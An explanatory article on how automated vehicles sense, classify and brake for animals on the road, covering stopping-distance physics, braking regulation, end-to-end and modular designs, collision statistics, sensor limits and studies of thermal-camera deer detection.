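# How automated vehicles detect, classify and weigh animals on the road

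## The steps between sensing an animal and braking for it

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which software steers, brakes and accelerates for some or all of a trip. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, and many privately owned cars do most of the driving while a person supervises. All of them share the road with deer, dogs, cats and smaller animals, which often appear with little warning. Whether the vehicle stops in time depends on both physics and software, and the software reflects its developers' choices, including how much hard braking they think an animal justifies.

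### From sensor data to the brakes

The classic design divides driving into a chain of programs, each using the output of the one before. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) lists programs for sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control, and another that locates the vehicle on a map. Suppose a deer steps out of the trees onto a two-lane road some way ahead of the car.

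First, cameras record the scene many times a second, as do radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) on many vehicles. At this point, a deer is a patch of pixels and perhaps a small cluster of laser returns that the system has not yet distinguished from the trees behind it.

Perception turns these data into a list of objects in three operations. Detection locates each object, typically as a box with a position, a size and a confidence score. The system discards boxes that score below a threshold chosen by the developers. A lower threshold makes the system miss fewer deer, but it also makes the car brake for shadows more often. Classification then assigns each remaining box a category from the label set, the fixed list of categories that the developers trained the system to tell apart. A deer may be labeled "animal", "unknown" or, wrongly, a cyclist. The category matters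 because few objects on a road warrant an emergency stop. Popular Science's *Why are ‘driverless’ cars still hitting things?* points out that a car can't stop for every small branch. The software therefore has to distinguish a branch from a small dog. A single neural network often performs detection and classification in one pass, but a correct box can still have the wrong label.

The last step in perception is tracking, which links boxes from successive moments into one object and computes its speed and heading. A single camera image cannot show whether the deer is standing or running. Trackers commonly wait for several consistent detections before they confirm an object, which removes many false positives but delays confirmation by a fraction of a second.

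The prediction step takes the tracked, labeled object and generates one or more paths it might follow over the next few seconds. The crudest method extends the object's current motion in a straight line. Font and Brown used this method for the controller in their simulations of a car meeting a deer (*Investigating the effects of roadside cover on safe speeds for autonomous driving*), partly because suitable models of deer movement are scarce.

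The planner then compares paths in which the vehicle holds its lane at speed, brakes gently, brakes hard or steers around the animal. It scores each path with a cost function, a formula that adds up collision risk, discomfort and departure from the lane, and picks the path with the lowest score. Font and Brown's controller plans one second ahead, but it carries out only the first step of each plan and recalculates every tenth of a second. It can therefore correct a wrong prediction about the deer, because each new calculation starts from the deer's actual position.

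The control software converts the chosen path into brake pressure and steering angle. It receives only a target path and speed, with no data about the deer.

An error at one step usually affects the steps after it and rarely those before it. After a Tesla in driver-assistance mode struck a deer without braking, Sayan Mitra, an engineer at the University of Illinois, told Popular Science that the camera image may have held too few features for reliable detection, because the deer was small and gray, stood on gray pavement and lined up with the road markings. Mitra was working from dashcam footage rather than the car's logs, but his explanation is plausible. If it is right, it made no difference how heavily the planner weighed animals, because a planner cannot brake for an object that is missing from its input.

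Once the system has detected an object, the software can treat an animal differently from a person at three points. The first is the label set, which may have several categories for people but only one for all animals, or none. The second is movement prediction. Developers have far more recordings of people walking than of deer bolting, so the software may predict a deer's movement more crudely. The third is the weight that the planner's cost function gives to hitting an object of each class. If animals have a lower weight, the chance of collision must be higher before the planner brakes hard. If the planner looks up weights by label, a deer labeled "unknown" gets whatever weight the developers chose for unknown objects.

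### Stopping distance

The vehicle keeps moving while these steps run. Its stopping distance, counted from the moment the sensors could first register the animal until the vehicle stands still, has two parts. If *t* seconds pass before the brakes take hold, a vehicle at speed *v* covers *v·t* in that time. From then on, under a constant deceleration *a*, the speed falls evenly to zero in *v/a* seconds. The average speed during braking is *v*/2, so the braking distance is (*v*/2)·(*v/a*), or *v*²/(2*a*). The total is

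*d* = *v·t* + *v*²/(2*a*)

If a car starts braking after a delay of 0.5 s and slows at 7 m/s², which is a hard stop on a dry road, its stopping distance depends on its initial speed. At 30 mph (13.4 m/s), it travels 6.7 m before braking and 12.8 m while braking, about 20 m in all. At 65 mph (29 m/s), it travels 14.5 m before braking and 60 m while braking, about 75 m in all. Braking distance rises with the square of the speed, so it grows almost fivefold when the speed a little more than doubles.

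If the system first registers a motionless deer at 60 m, the car at 30 mph stops with 40 m to spare. Under the same assumptions, the car at 65 mph is still doing about 32 mph when it reaches the deer. Braking late is still much better than not braking, because it removes roughly three quarters of the car's kinetic energy before impact.

Road grip affects stopping distance more than computing speed does. Font and Brown assume braking at 0.6 g (5.9 m/s²) to allow for wet roads, which lengthens the 65 mph stop to about 86 m. Tesla's notes for an August 2026 update, which the tracking site Tessie reproduces in *Version 2026.21.5* (2026), list a 20% faster reaction time. For a half-second delay, that would save a tenth of a second, or about 3 m at 65 mph.

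The formula also assumes that the animal stays still, but a deer may keep running and clear the lane before the car arrives, or turn toward the car and shorten the gap. With a 60 m sensing range, no delay and braking at 0.6 g, a car can stop for a stationary object from almost 60 mph. Font and Brown simulated cars with those figures and used a search algorithm to find the deer movements that were hardest to avoid. They concluded that such cars should probably stay below about 19 m/s (42 mph) in high-risk areas, even with no vegetation to hide the deer. This limit is based on the worst case the algorithm found, which they note may never happen on a real road.

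### Emergency braking, driver assistance and driverless systems

Not every car with some automation performs every step from sensing to braking, and who must respond to the deer varies from system to system. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering society SAE International, provides the industry's common vocabulary. It sorts systems into six levels, from no automation (Level 0) to full automation (Level 5), by the role their designers intend for the human. Automatic emergency braking falls outside the levels because it acts only briefly and the human remains the driver.

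Such braking is nevertheless the form of automation that most animals are likely to meet. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, says in its press release *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* (November 24, 2026) that it is standard on almost all light vehicles. Its performance rule is *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, published in the eCFR, the online text of US federal regulations. The rule's definition covers imminent collisions with "vehicles, objects, and road users", but its collision-avoidance tests use only a dummy vehicle and adult and child mannequins, and no test involves an animal. The requirement to brake for pedestrians applies only below 73 km/h (45 mph), so a car travelling at 65 mph on a rural road could meet the standard without reacting to a person or a deer.

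Two further tests check that the car does not brake without cause. The car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate used to cover roadworks in one test and between two parked vehicles in the other, and the system must add less than 0.25 g of braking. Manufacturers therefore have a regulatory reason to suppress braking for doubtful objects, but none to brake for animals. The test track also has better grip than most roads. It is dry, with a peak friction coefficient of 1.02, which would in principle allow a deceleration of about 10 m/s². Even there, according to NHTSA, current systems have trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency has proposed moving the main compliance date from September 2029 to September 2031 and is asking for data on false-positive braking.

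At Level 2, the software steers, brakes and accelerates continuously while a human supervises. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is the best-known example. Tesla's *Article 39*, a submission in support of European approval, states that the driver keeps full responsibility for supervising the surroundings and for completing the task of detecting and responding to objects. The system may well brake for a deer, but the driver is responsible for braking if it doesn't. This applies even to a driver who has stopped paying attention, because SAE assigns roles by how the system is designed rather than by what people actually do.

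A Level 4 system drives without human backup within set conditions, such as a mapped part of a city. SAE's public chart (2022) gives local driverless taxis as an example. Nobody in the car is responsible for noticing an animal. SAE therefore treats crash avoidance as part of what any system at Levels 3 to 5 does, but its document only defines terms and sets no performance standard for animals or anything else.

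A car's automation level doesn't reliably indicate what its software can do. Tesla argues that Level 2 describes the division of responsibility, not the technology. According to its August 2026 notes, as reproduced by Tessie, the supervised product and the company's robotaxis use a unified model. Much the same network may therefore have to detect a deer whether the car has a driver who is responsible for the driving or nobody at the wheel.

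### Modular and end-to-end designs

In a modular system, engineers build and test the programs in the chain from sensing to control separately. The main advantage, according to *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), is that engineers can identify the module that malfunctioned. After a collision with a dog, they can check the logs for a box around the dog, then for the box's label, the dog's predicted path and the scores of the paths the planner rejected.

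The design has drawbacks. Nebot and Berrio Perez stress the long tail of rare situations, which are too varied for anyone to write rules for them all. A moose at a roundabout is one example. Teams building separate modules can also work toward conflicting goals. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, observes that perception teams may optimize detection scores that have little to do with good planning. For instance, a detector could score higher by finding more cows in distant fields without helping the vehicle avoid a deer in its lane.

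An end-to-end system replaces the separately built programs with a single model that developers train as a whole to turn sensor data into driving commands. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe two stages of training. In the first, the model imitates recorded human driving, so it learns how the recorded drivers responded to animals. Nebot and Berrio Perez warn that examples of rare events are sparse and that people respond to them inconsistently. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model practices on difficult cases, many of them simulated, and developers reward outcomes such as wider safety margins and smoother speed changes.

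Such a design still has the three places where a modular system can distinguish an animal from a person, but they are harder to find. There may be no explicit label "deer" and no number that an engineer could identify as the weight given to the deer. How the system treats the animal depends on which recordings it was trained on and what its developers rewarded. Tesla gave a rare account of such choices in its August 2026 notes, available in Tessie's copy. It reported improving its handling of "small animals" by concentrating reinforcement learning on harder examples and adding rewards for "better proactive safety". It did not define a small animal or give the size of the rewards.

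Using a single network also makes failures harder to diagnose. Nebot and Berrio Perez say Tesla switched to a single network in version 12 of its software, released in 2024. If the Tesla that hit the gray deer was running that version or a later one, it had no separate perception module of the kind Mitra suspected. An outside observer could not distinguish a failure to register the deer from a learned failure to brake for it.

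Waymo, which runs the largest American driverless taxi service, makes a selling point of not relying on a purely end-to-end system. Its software chief told Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that such systems do not meet the company's safety bar at the scale on which it operates. Waymo competes with Tesla, and the contrast between their systems is less stark than the remark suggests. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a hybrid. Developers train the model end to end, but it also outputs explicit objects and their attributes, and separate software checks each proposed trajectory before the car follows it. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out that much of this resembles what Tesla and its rival Wayve describe.

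The explicit objects matter most for animals because they let Waymo's engineers establish after a collision whether the system had registered the animal. Outsiders cannot check this. Jones (2025) reported in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* that several deadly incidents involving pets had prompted the company to publish its account of the design. That account names no animal category and does not give the criteria the checking layer uses to reject a trajectory.

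## How often vehicles hit animals and what the records miss

How much these design choices matter depends partly on how often vehicles hit animals, and most of the evidence comes from human drivers. American insurers receive an estimated 1.6 to 1.8 million claims a year for collisions with animals, and about 200 people a year die in US crashes that begin when a vehicle hits an animal. Both figures leave out most of the animals that vehicles kill.

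### Claims, police reports and carcasses

Insurance claims give the largest regular count. State Farm, the biggest US car insurer, estimates the industry-wide number of animal collision claims each year. Its estimate for July 2023 to June 2024 was over 1.8 million, nearly 1.3 million of them for deer, according to CollisionWeek's *State Farm Data Shows Odds of Hitting an Animal Down Slightly* (2024). For the following twelve months, State Farm (2025) estimated 1.7 million claims, over 1.1 million of them for deer. State Farm's *How likely are you to have an animal collision?* gives the newest estimate, over 1.6 million claims for July 2025 to June 2026, and puts the average driver's chance of a collision at 1 in 145. Deer still rank first, but the company gives no separate number for them.

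These figures count insurance claims for damage to cars. In the US, comprehensive coverage pays for animal strikes, so a collision is counted only if the driver has that coverage and the repair costs more than the deductible. Some claims involve no collision. Rodents rank second on State Farm's latest list, and the company's claims data include damage from rodents chewing wires, according to its 2025 release.

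Insurers also record species poorly. Claims Journal (2018) reported 1.74 million animal claims for 2014 to 2017, of which only about 640,000 named one of the five most common animals. Claims that named a deer fell by 30% over those years, while total animal claims rose by 6%. Claims that named raccoons, dogs or turkeys also fell, so the most likely explanation is that staff recorded the species less often. The Highway Loss Data Institute, which pools insurers' data, has no information on species. Its bulletin *Losses due to animal strikes* (2024) reported 6.8 claims per 1,000 insured vehicle years from 2014 to 2023, or about one claim a year for every 147 vehicles, which is close to State Farm's latest odds.

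Police reports give a much smaller number. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity, found an average of 353,800 police-reported animal crashes a year from 2020 to 2024, or about one for every five insurance claims (Potter, *Animals Are Involved In More Than 350,000 Crashes A Year*). The number depends heavily on what each state requires drivers and officers to report. North Dakota restricted its requirement to crashes with injuries or deaths in 2013, and its yearly count of wildlife collisions dropped from 3,488 to 133 (Bello, Mwakalonge and colleagues, 2026, *Recovering Hidden Wildlife-Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data*).

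Road crews who clear carcasses find many animals that police never hear about. Bello and colleagues cite research in which crews recovered five to ten carcasses for every collision in a police report. The ratio was lower in Montana, where over one decade crews counted 60,858 carcasses and the highway patrol logged 23,718 collisions. Carcass counts are also incomplete, because an injured deer may die in the woods and crews do not patrol every road.

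Researchers estimate the total number of collisions by scaling up the recorded cases to allow for missing ones. In *Real-time Deer Detection and Warning in Connected Vehicles*, Puppala, Sarasua and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate of more than 2.1 million deer collisions a year, compared with the 1.3 million deer claims for 2023–24. Bello and colleagues cite an older national figure of one to two million collisions with all large mammals. The figures vary mainly because of how they allow for unreported collisions, which nobody can observe directly.

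A single collision may therefore appear in several of these records or in none. If a driver without comprehensive cover clips a deer, finds a cracked headlight and drives on, and the deer dies 100 m from the road, no insurer, police force or road crew would count the collision.

### Finding animal crashes in police files

Even when police report a crash, the record may not show that an animal was involved, because the officer may leave the relevant field blank or choose another code. In November 2026 Bello and colleagues tested whether a classifier could find these cases from the rest of the report. They assembled 4.9 million crash records from Colorado, Utah, Iowa and Illinois and trained a separate model for each state.

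They first removed fields that reveal whether a crash involved an animal, such as a "first harmful event" entry that reads "animal". They dropped a field if, for any one of its values, at least 85% of the records with that value were animal crashes and those records made up at least 15% of all animal crashes. This removed ten of Iowa's fifteen fields. Iowa's abbreviated report for animal crashes omits details such as weather, lighting and road surface, so the "not applicable" code in those fields was enough to identify an animal crash.

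The models were then trained on the remaining records. Each is a gradient-boosted classifier, a long series of small decision trees in which each tree corrects errors made by earlier ones. It estimates the probability that a record describes an animal crash. In Utah, that probability was higher when a single vehicle ran off the road in the dark, away from a junction and outside peak hours.

To score the models, the researchers used average precision. Precision is the share of flagged records that really are animal crashes, and recall is the share of all animal crashes that the model flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging a record raises recall but usually costs precision. If *P*ₖ and *R*ₖ are the precision and recall at the *k*-th threshold, then

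average precision = Σₖ (*R*ₖ − *R*ₖ₋₁) · *P*ₖ

A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of crashes in the file that involve animals, roughly 0.04 in Utah and Colorado.

| State | Share of crashes coded as animal crashes | Fields the model could use | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | 4.4% | 23 | 0.88 |
| Illinois | 5.3% | 20 | 0.87 |
| Iowa | 14.0% | 8 | 0.80 |
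| Colorado | 3.8% | 10 | 0.64 |

Animal crashes are about equally rare in Utah and Colorado, so Bello and colleagues attribute the gap in average precision between the two states to Utah's fuller records. Their evidence partly supports this. When they added Utah's fields one at a time, average precision rose from 0.16 with one field to 0.87 with all 23. But when they restricted each state to eight fields, Utah still scored 0.78 and Colorado 0.58, so most of the gap remained. Which details a state records and how carefully officers fill them in probably matter at least as much as the number of fields.

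The same probabilities can be used to estimate how many animal crashes a file contains, regardless of how officers coded them. The method starts with a guess at the overall share, adjusts every record's probability to fit that share, averages the results to get a new share, and repeats until the share stops changing. To test it, the researchers took Colorado's known animal crashes and relabeled half of them as non-animal crashes. These hidden crashes made up 1.91% of all records, and the method estimated 1.89%. A model retrained on the altered labels still flagged 86% of the hidden crashes.

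The researchers created the gap in this test themselves, and they say that it demonstrates the mechanism rather than a rate measured in the field, so it does not show how many animal crashes Colorado's police fail to code. The method assumes that omissions are spread fairly evenly, but officers may tend to miss one kind of crash, such as a car found against a tree after the deer has run off. The test also used Colorado's own coded rate as the "true" rate, so it counted any animal crash the state had already missed as an ordinary crash. A state without good labels can't simply use a model trained on other states' data. When trained on the other three states, the method estimated Iowa's 14% at between 1% and 3% and Illinois's 5.3% at almost zero. The method can also only search crashes that have a police report, and most animal collisions do not have one.

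### Deaths, injuries and the size of the animal

Deaths are easier to count, though definitions differ. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026) lists 210 deaths in 2024 and 234 in 2023. The 2023 figure is the highest since the series began in 1975, when there were 89 deaths. The average for 2020 to 2024 is 200 a year. For the same five years, Potter reports that the AAA Foundation found 277 deaths a year, along with 49,725 injuries.

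The difference probably comes from which crashes each source counts. IIHS includes a crash only if hitting an animal was the first harmful event. *Crashes Involving Animals* (2026), the AAA Foundation's project description, also covers drivers who crash while trying to avoid a large animal. A driver who misses a deer and hits a tree would therefore appear only in the foundation's count. Some authors use a still higher estimate of about 440 deaths and 59,000 injuries a year. *Numbers of human fatalities, injuries, and illnesses in the United States* (Conover, 2019) is the source of that estimate and drew on published and unpublished papers, government reports and websites.

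Motorcyclists account for nearly half of the deaths in the AAA Foundation's count. The share was higher in Wisconsin in 2024, where the state Department of Transportation recorded 17,432 deer crashes that injured 707 people and killed nine, seven of them on motorcycles. Better braking by automated cars would do little for these riders. Hitting a deer is usually expensive for people in cars, but not deadly.

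The federal database of fatal crashes does not record what kind of animal a vehicle hit. IIHS cites a review of 147 fatal animal crashes in nine states from 2000 to 2002, in which 77% of the animals were deer. The others included cattle, horses, dogs, bears, cats and opossums, so even a small animal can cause a fatal crash.

The cost of a collision varies widely by species. The Center for Large Landscape Conservation's *Wildlife-Vehicle Collisions* puts the average cost of injury and property damage per collision at $14,000 for a deer, $45,000 for an elk and $82,000 for a moose. The moose figure exceeds the value of most cars, so much of it must come from injuries and deaths.

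Mass explains some of this. If a car of mass *M* hits a stationary animal of mass *m* and the two move on together, the car loses a fraction *m*/(*M* + *m*) of its speed. An 1,800 kg car travelling at 65 mph would lose about 4% of its speed, or 2 to 3 mph, if it hit a 70 kg deer, and 20%, or 13 mph, if it hit a 450 kg moose. A belted occupant would normally survive a 13 mph change without serious injury, so the sudden loss of speed is not the main danger.

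A moose is dangerous mainly because of its height. A deer's body is roughly level with the front of a car, so the bumper and hood absorb much of the impact. A moose's body is above the hood of an ordinary car. The bumper knocks the legs away, and the body, weighing several hundred kilograms, hits the windshield and roof pillars at close to the car's full speed. These parts protect the occupants' heads but are much weaker than the front of the car.

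Places with more moose might therefore expect more harm per collision. In Sweden, a country of about ten million people, drivers hit about 20 moose a day in the mid-2010s, or some 7,000 a year, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Will Driverless Cars Mean Less Roadkill?*. *Combined Radar and Magnetometer Sensor Network with LoRa-Mediated Awareness* (Makovetskyi and Thomsen, 2026) cites Traffic Injury Research Foundation figures showing 570 deaths from wildlife collisions in Canada between 2000 and 2020. That is about 27 a year, a somewhat higher rate per head than the IIHS count gives for the United States. The Western Producer's *Animal, vehicle collisions come with steep costs* reports an estimate of four to eight collisions with large animals every hour in Canada, or 35,000 to 70,000 a year. For Europe, Makovetskyi and Thomsen cite about 300 deaths and 30,000 injuries a year from collisions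 with hoofed animals. In Australia, drivers hit kangaroos more often than any other large animal. These figures are not strictly comparable with the American ones because countries differ in their reporting rules and in which animals they count.

### Season and time of day

Insurance claims for animal strikes peak in November, during the deer mating season. HLDI found an average of 13.8 claims per 1,000 insured vehicle years that month, compared with 4.3 in August. The average payment was also highest in November, at $4,997, probably because deer make up a larger share of the animals that drivers hit then. In Crawford County, Pennsylvania, the November rate was 91 claims per 1,000, while rates in Florida and Arizona varied little over the year.

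Human deaths in collisions with animals peak earlier in the year than insurance claims do. October to December accounted for 41% of State Farm's claims in 2024–25, but only 29% of the deaths that IIHS counted from 2015 to 2024. July to September had the most deaths, with 33%. Motorcycles are the likely reason, because people ride more in summer and HLDI's claims exclude motorcycles. A developer who relied on claims alone would conclude that the problem is concentrated in autumn and miss much of the season when deaths are highest.

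Most deer collisions happen in poor light. Of the 1,569 deer crashes Massachusetts recorded from October to December 2024, 79% occurred outside daylight hours, most commonly near sunset, according to WHAI's *AAA Northeast issues deer advisory; deer crashes spike between October and December*. Potter reports that animal crashes nationwide tend to occur on rural roads with speed limits of 45 mph or more, often after dark. An automated car is therefore most likely to meet a deer when its cameras have little light and its stopping distance is long.

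### Animals that leave almost no record

Most of the animals that vehicles kill are too small to damage a car. Smithsonian magazine puts the total at hundreds of millions a year in the United States, including small animals such as amphibians and rodents. If the true number is at least 200 million, fewer than one death in a hundred leads to an insurance claim. The total is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because traffic and scavengers quickly remove small carcasses, and no authority has a routine reason to count them.

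The claims data cannot be scaled up to cover small birds and mammals. The only bird among State Farm's ten most common animals is the turkey, which is heavy enough to break a windshield. Collisions with sparrows and thrushes do not appear in such data. Rodents rank high, but partly because they damage parked cars, so the list reflects what small mammals cost car owners more than the number killed by cars.

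Pets have slightly better records. Dogs rank fourth and cats seventh on State Farm's latest list, which doesn't include numbers. In the 2014–2017 data from Claims Journal, dogs made up about 3% of the claims that named one of the top five animals. The same share of 1.6 million claims would be about 50,000 dogs a year, a crude estimate that covers only dogs that damaged an insured car. Bello and colleagues cite a study of Texas police reports in which 31% of animal crashes involved domestic animals, including livestock. Cats rarely do much damage to a car, so claims probably cover only a small fraction of the cats killed.

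Each record exists because someone suffered a loss or had to clear the road. Insurers count claims for vehicle damage, police count crashes, and road crews count carcasses large enough to be a hazard or a nuisance. The AAA Foundation's project covers only large animals. These limits suit each organization's purposes, but they also affect which animals appear to be a safety problem when others use the data later.

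Cost–benefit models for fences and wildlife crossings multiply the number of collisions on a stretch of road by the cost of each, and compare the result with the price of the fence or crossing. The Western Producer reports that a research team put the yearly cost of hitting deer, elk and moose on a 50 km stretch of Highway 3 in Alberta at $909,000, and found that underpasses and fencing would pay for themselves at many sites. On a stretch where cars killed thousands of frogs but no deer, the collision cost would be about zero, so the same calculation would never justify a fence.

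*Cost–Benefit Analyses of Mitigation Measures Along Highways for Large Animal Species*, by Huijser, Duffield and colleagues, updates a widely used American model that covers only large animals. A Western Transportation Institute presentation of the update (2022) lists biological conservation among the things the model does not yet include. One version of the update does include "passive use" values, meaning what people would pay for the animals to exist even if they never hunt or see them. With these values, the cost of an elk collision rose to 4.19 times its 2007 level, compared with 2.60 times for vehicle repair and human injuries and deaths alone. Even this version values the elk by what it is worth to people and has no separate entry for the animal's own injury or death.

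The same bias affects any comparison between automated vehicles and human drivers. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so 1.6 million claims amount to roughly one per two million miles. A company could compare its own deer collisions with a rate like this, after adjusting for the fact that driverless taxis work mostly in cities. There is no reliable human rate for cats or squirrels, which are among the animals a city taxi meets most often.

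## Detecting an animal in time, by day and at night

To stop for a motionless animal, a car has to detect it from at least 20 m away at 30 mph and at least 75 m away at 65 mph, often in the dark. Cameras, lidar, radar and thermal cameras each pick up a different physical signal from an animal, and each fails in different conditions.

### The signals an animal gives

An ordinary camera records reflected light. By day there is plenty of it, and the main difficulties are the animal's size and background, as with a cat behind long grass or a brown deer among tree trunks. At night the camera may collect too little light to distinguish the animal from the road.

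Suppose the road surface sends *N* photons to each pixel during one exposure, and the animal covers *n* pixels. Its brightness differs from the road's by a fraction *C*, the contrast. The animal then changes the total count by *C·n·N* photons. Photons arrive at random, so the count fluctuates by about √(*n·N*) anyway. The ratio of signal to noise is

*C·n·N* / √(*n·N*) = *C*·√(*n·N*)

If the headlights are the only light, *n* and *N* both fall with the square of the distance, and so does the ratio. Doubling the distance to an animal therefore cuts the ratio to a quarter. Contrast matters more than brightness, because cutting the light to a quarter only halves the ratio, while the same cut in contrast reduces it to a quarter. For a gray cat on gray asphalt, *C* is close to zero, so the camera depends on secondary cues such as movement, a shadow under the body, or eyeshine. Eyeshine is headlight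 light that a layer behind the retina of cats, dogs and deer reflects back toward the car, so an animal that is looking away gives none. Rain makes detection harder because a wet road mirrors other lights and drops on the lens blur the image.

Lidar emits its own near-infrared pulses and times their echoes, so it works in the dark. A gray cat differs from gray asphalt in the lidar data because its back is 25 cm above the road. Small animals are harder to detect at a distance because the pulses spread out and fewer of them hit the animal. Dark or wet fur also reflects less of each pulse. Perception software usually removes echoes from the ground, and it may also remove those from a low animal. Tall grass blocks pulses, and fog or heavy rain scatters them.

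Radar uses radio waves, which pass through rain and fog with little loss, but animals reflect them much less strongly than metal does. The power that returns from an object is proportional to σ/*d*⁴, where *d* is its distance and σ its radar cross-section, the effective area that reflects the waves. The maximum range therefore grows only with the fourth root of σ. Rough values of σ are 10 m² for a car, 0.5 m² for a deer and 0.01 m² for a cat. A radar that can detect the car up to 250 m away would detect the deer up to about 120 m away and the cat up to about 45 m away.

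These are ideal ranges on an empty road. Radar measures speed along its line of sight, so an animal running toward the car is easy to pick out. An animal that stands still or crosses at right angles has almost the same line-of-sight speed as the signs and manhole covers around it. Developers often discount such returns so the car doesn't brake for a manhole cover. Most automotive radars also measure angles coarsely, which makes it hard to tell whether a deer is in the lane or beside it.

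A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that every surface emits according to its temperature. At the temperature of a living body, most of this radiation has a wavelength near 10 micrometers, about twenty times that of visible light. Darkness and camouflage don't affect this radiation. But fur insulates, so the outside of a deer's coat may be only a few degrees warmer than the air, while the face and other thinly furred parts are warmer. Asphalt stays warm after sunset, so on a summer evening the road may be as warm as the coat. Frogs and snakes stay close to the temperature of their surroundings, so a thermal camera is little help in detecting them.

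Resolution limits three of the four sensors in the same way. The table shows how many rows of pixels or laser returns would fall on a deer 1 m tall and a cat 25 cm tall at the two stopping distances. The calculations use 0.03° per pixel for a good driving camera, 0.1° between lidar beams, and a cheap thermal camera with 256 pixels across a 50° view.

| Sensor | Deer at 20 m | Deer at 75 m | Cat at 20 m | Cat at 75 m |
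|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 95 | 25 | 24 | 6 |
| Lidar | 29 | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Cheap thermal camera | 15 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

At 30 mph, a lidar with this spacing gets enough returns from a cat to outline it while the car can still stop. At 65 mph, it gets only two rows of returns in time to stop, and these could equally come from a piece of tire. The camera gets the most rows at both speeds, but they don't help if all 24 match the road behind the cat.

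### Thermal cameras on the road and in the laboratory

Thermal cameras seem well suited to detecting deer, which are large, warm and most active around dusk and dawn. Puppala and colleagues built a system that detects deer with a thermal camera, then warns the driver and, by radio, other drivers nearby. They fixed a low-cost camera with 256 × 192 pixels to a windshield wiper, because thermal cameras do not work properly through car glass. Over four days in April 2025, they drove slowly around a neighborhood of Mars Hill, North Carolina, mostly near dawn and dusk. The weather ranged from clear to dense fog and heavy rain, with temperatures of 45 to 65°F (7 to 18°C).

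The researchers chose 12,037 of about 40,000 images and drew a box around each deer. About 70% of the chosen images showed deer only 10 to 60 feet (3 to 18 m) away. They used 9,118 images to train YOLOv8s, a small neural network that locates and labels objects in one pass, with "deer" as its only category. They used another 2,009 for tuning and 910 for the final test. The network found 96.0% of the deer in the test images, and 95.4% of its detections were correct.

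Its average precision was 98.8%, counting a predicted box as correct if its overlap with the hand-drawn box was at least half of the total area the two covered. Averaged over stricter overlap requirements, the score fell to 77.6%. The paper compares the 98.8% with 47% for the standard network, but that figure is for COCO, a benchmark with 80 kinds of everyday object, which is a much harder task than finding one kind of warm animal. The test images also came from the same neighborhood and the same four days as the training images, so they probably show some of the same deer.

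In the more informative field trial, the team returned to Mars Hill and tested the system at twilight and at night, often with deer partly behind vegetation. Accuracy was 87–98% within 20 feet (6 m), 70–83% at 50 to 70 feet and 65–75% at 80 to 100 feet. Beyond 100 feet (30 m), accuracy was too variable for the researchers to give a number. They do not report how many deer or drives these percentages represent.

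The time from image to alert, including the radio message to a second vehicle, was usually under 100 milliseconds and at most 160, a minor delay even at 65 mph. The wiring caused a larger delay. The system processed 21 to 25 images a second with a 1-foot cable between camera and computer, but only 5 to 7 with a 20-foot cable. At the slower rate, a car at 65 mph would travel 4 to 6 m between images.

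The system's main weakness is its short range. An automated car that detected a deer at 30 m and began braking half a second later could stop in time if it were going no faster than about 39 mph. At 65 mph, it would still be going about 56 mph when it reached the deer. The system only alerts a human driver, who might take another second and a half to brake, so the car would have to be going under 30 mph to stop in time.

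Puppala and colleagues blame the camera's low resolution, and the geometry supports this explanation. A sensor with 640 pixels across a 25° view would put as many pixels on a deer at 150 m as the cheap camera in the table does at 30 m. At 65 mph, 150 m is twice the stopping distance. But the sensor's view would be half as wide as the cheap camera's, so it could miss a deer approaching from the side.

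The system missed deer mainly when plants hid them or when they faced away, hiding the head and neck. Deer facing away may have been harder to detect because fur insulates the body, leaving the head among the warmest visible parts, though the network may also have relied on the head's shape. According to the paper, accuracy fell to 75–80% above 90°F (32°C), and sun-heated rocks raised the false-positive rate to 8–12%. However, the highest temperature the team recorded while collecting data was 65°F, so it is unclear how they measured this. The paper also puts ordinary cameras below 60% accuracy at night but describes no side-by-side test.

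A larger obstacle to training such systems is the shortage of labeled thermal images of animals. In *Synthetic Thermal Image Generation for Real-Time Animal Detection Under Low-Visibility Conditions* (September 2026), Momoh and Ahmed tried to make them from ordinary photographs. They used CycleGAN-Turbo, an image-translation network, to redraw 514 pictures of deer, sables and weasels from a wildlife dataset in the style of thermal images. The network learns from separate collections of ordinary and thermal pictures, which don't have to show the same scenes. It must also be able to turn each result back into something close to the original, which preserves the animal's outline. The boxes drawn on the original photographs therefore still fit, so nobody has to label the new images.

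Momoh and Ahmed then trained seven detection networks on 408 of the synthetic images and tested them on the other 106. The best, RT-DETR, reached an average precision of 96.1% at the half-overlap standard and 74.0% at the stricter one. For comparison, they trained the same networks on 60 real thermal images of six kinds of animal, along with flipped, blurred and otherwise altered copies. The best network in this second group reached 98.8% and 95.7% on the same two measures.

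The comparison does not establish that synthetic images can replace real ones. The networks trained on synthetic images were apparently also scored on synthetic images, so the result shows that they learned to find animals in CycleGAN-Turbo's output. The researchers also used the validation scores to choose the best version of each network, which tends to inflate those scores. Sixty real photographs are very few, and if altered copies of one photograph ended up in both the training and the test set, the high scores would come partly from recognizing the same picture. Momoh and Ahmed warn against direct comparison and leave tests on independent thermal data to future work.

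A color photograph does not record temperature, so the translation network has to estimate it from appearance. The network can learn that animals are usually bright in thermal images, but a detector trained on its output may get few examples of a deer whose coat is as cool as the grass or a rock still warm from the sun. Real thermal cameras perform poorly in these cases.

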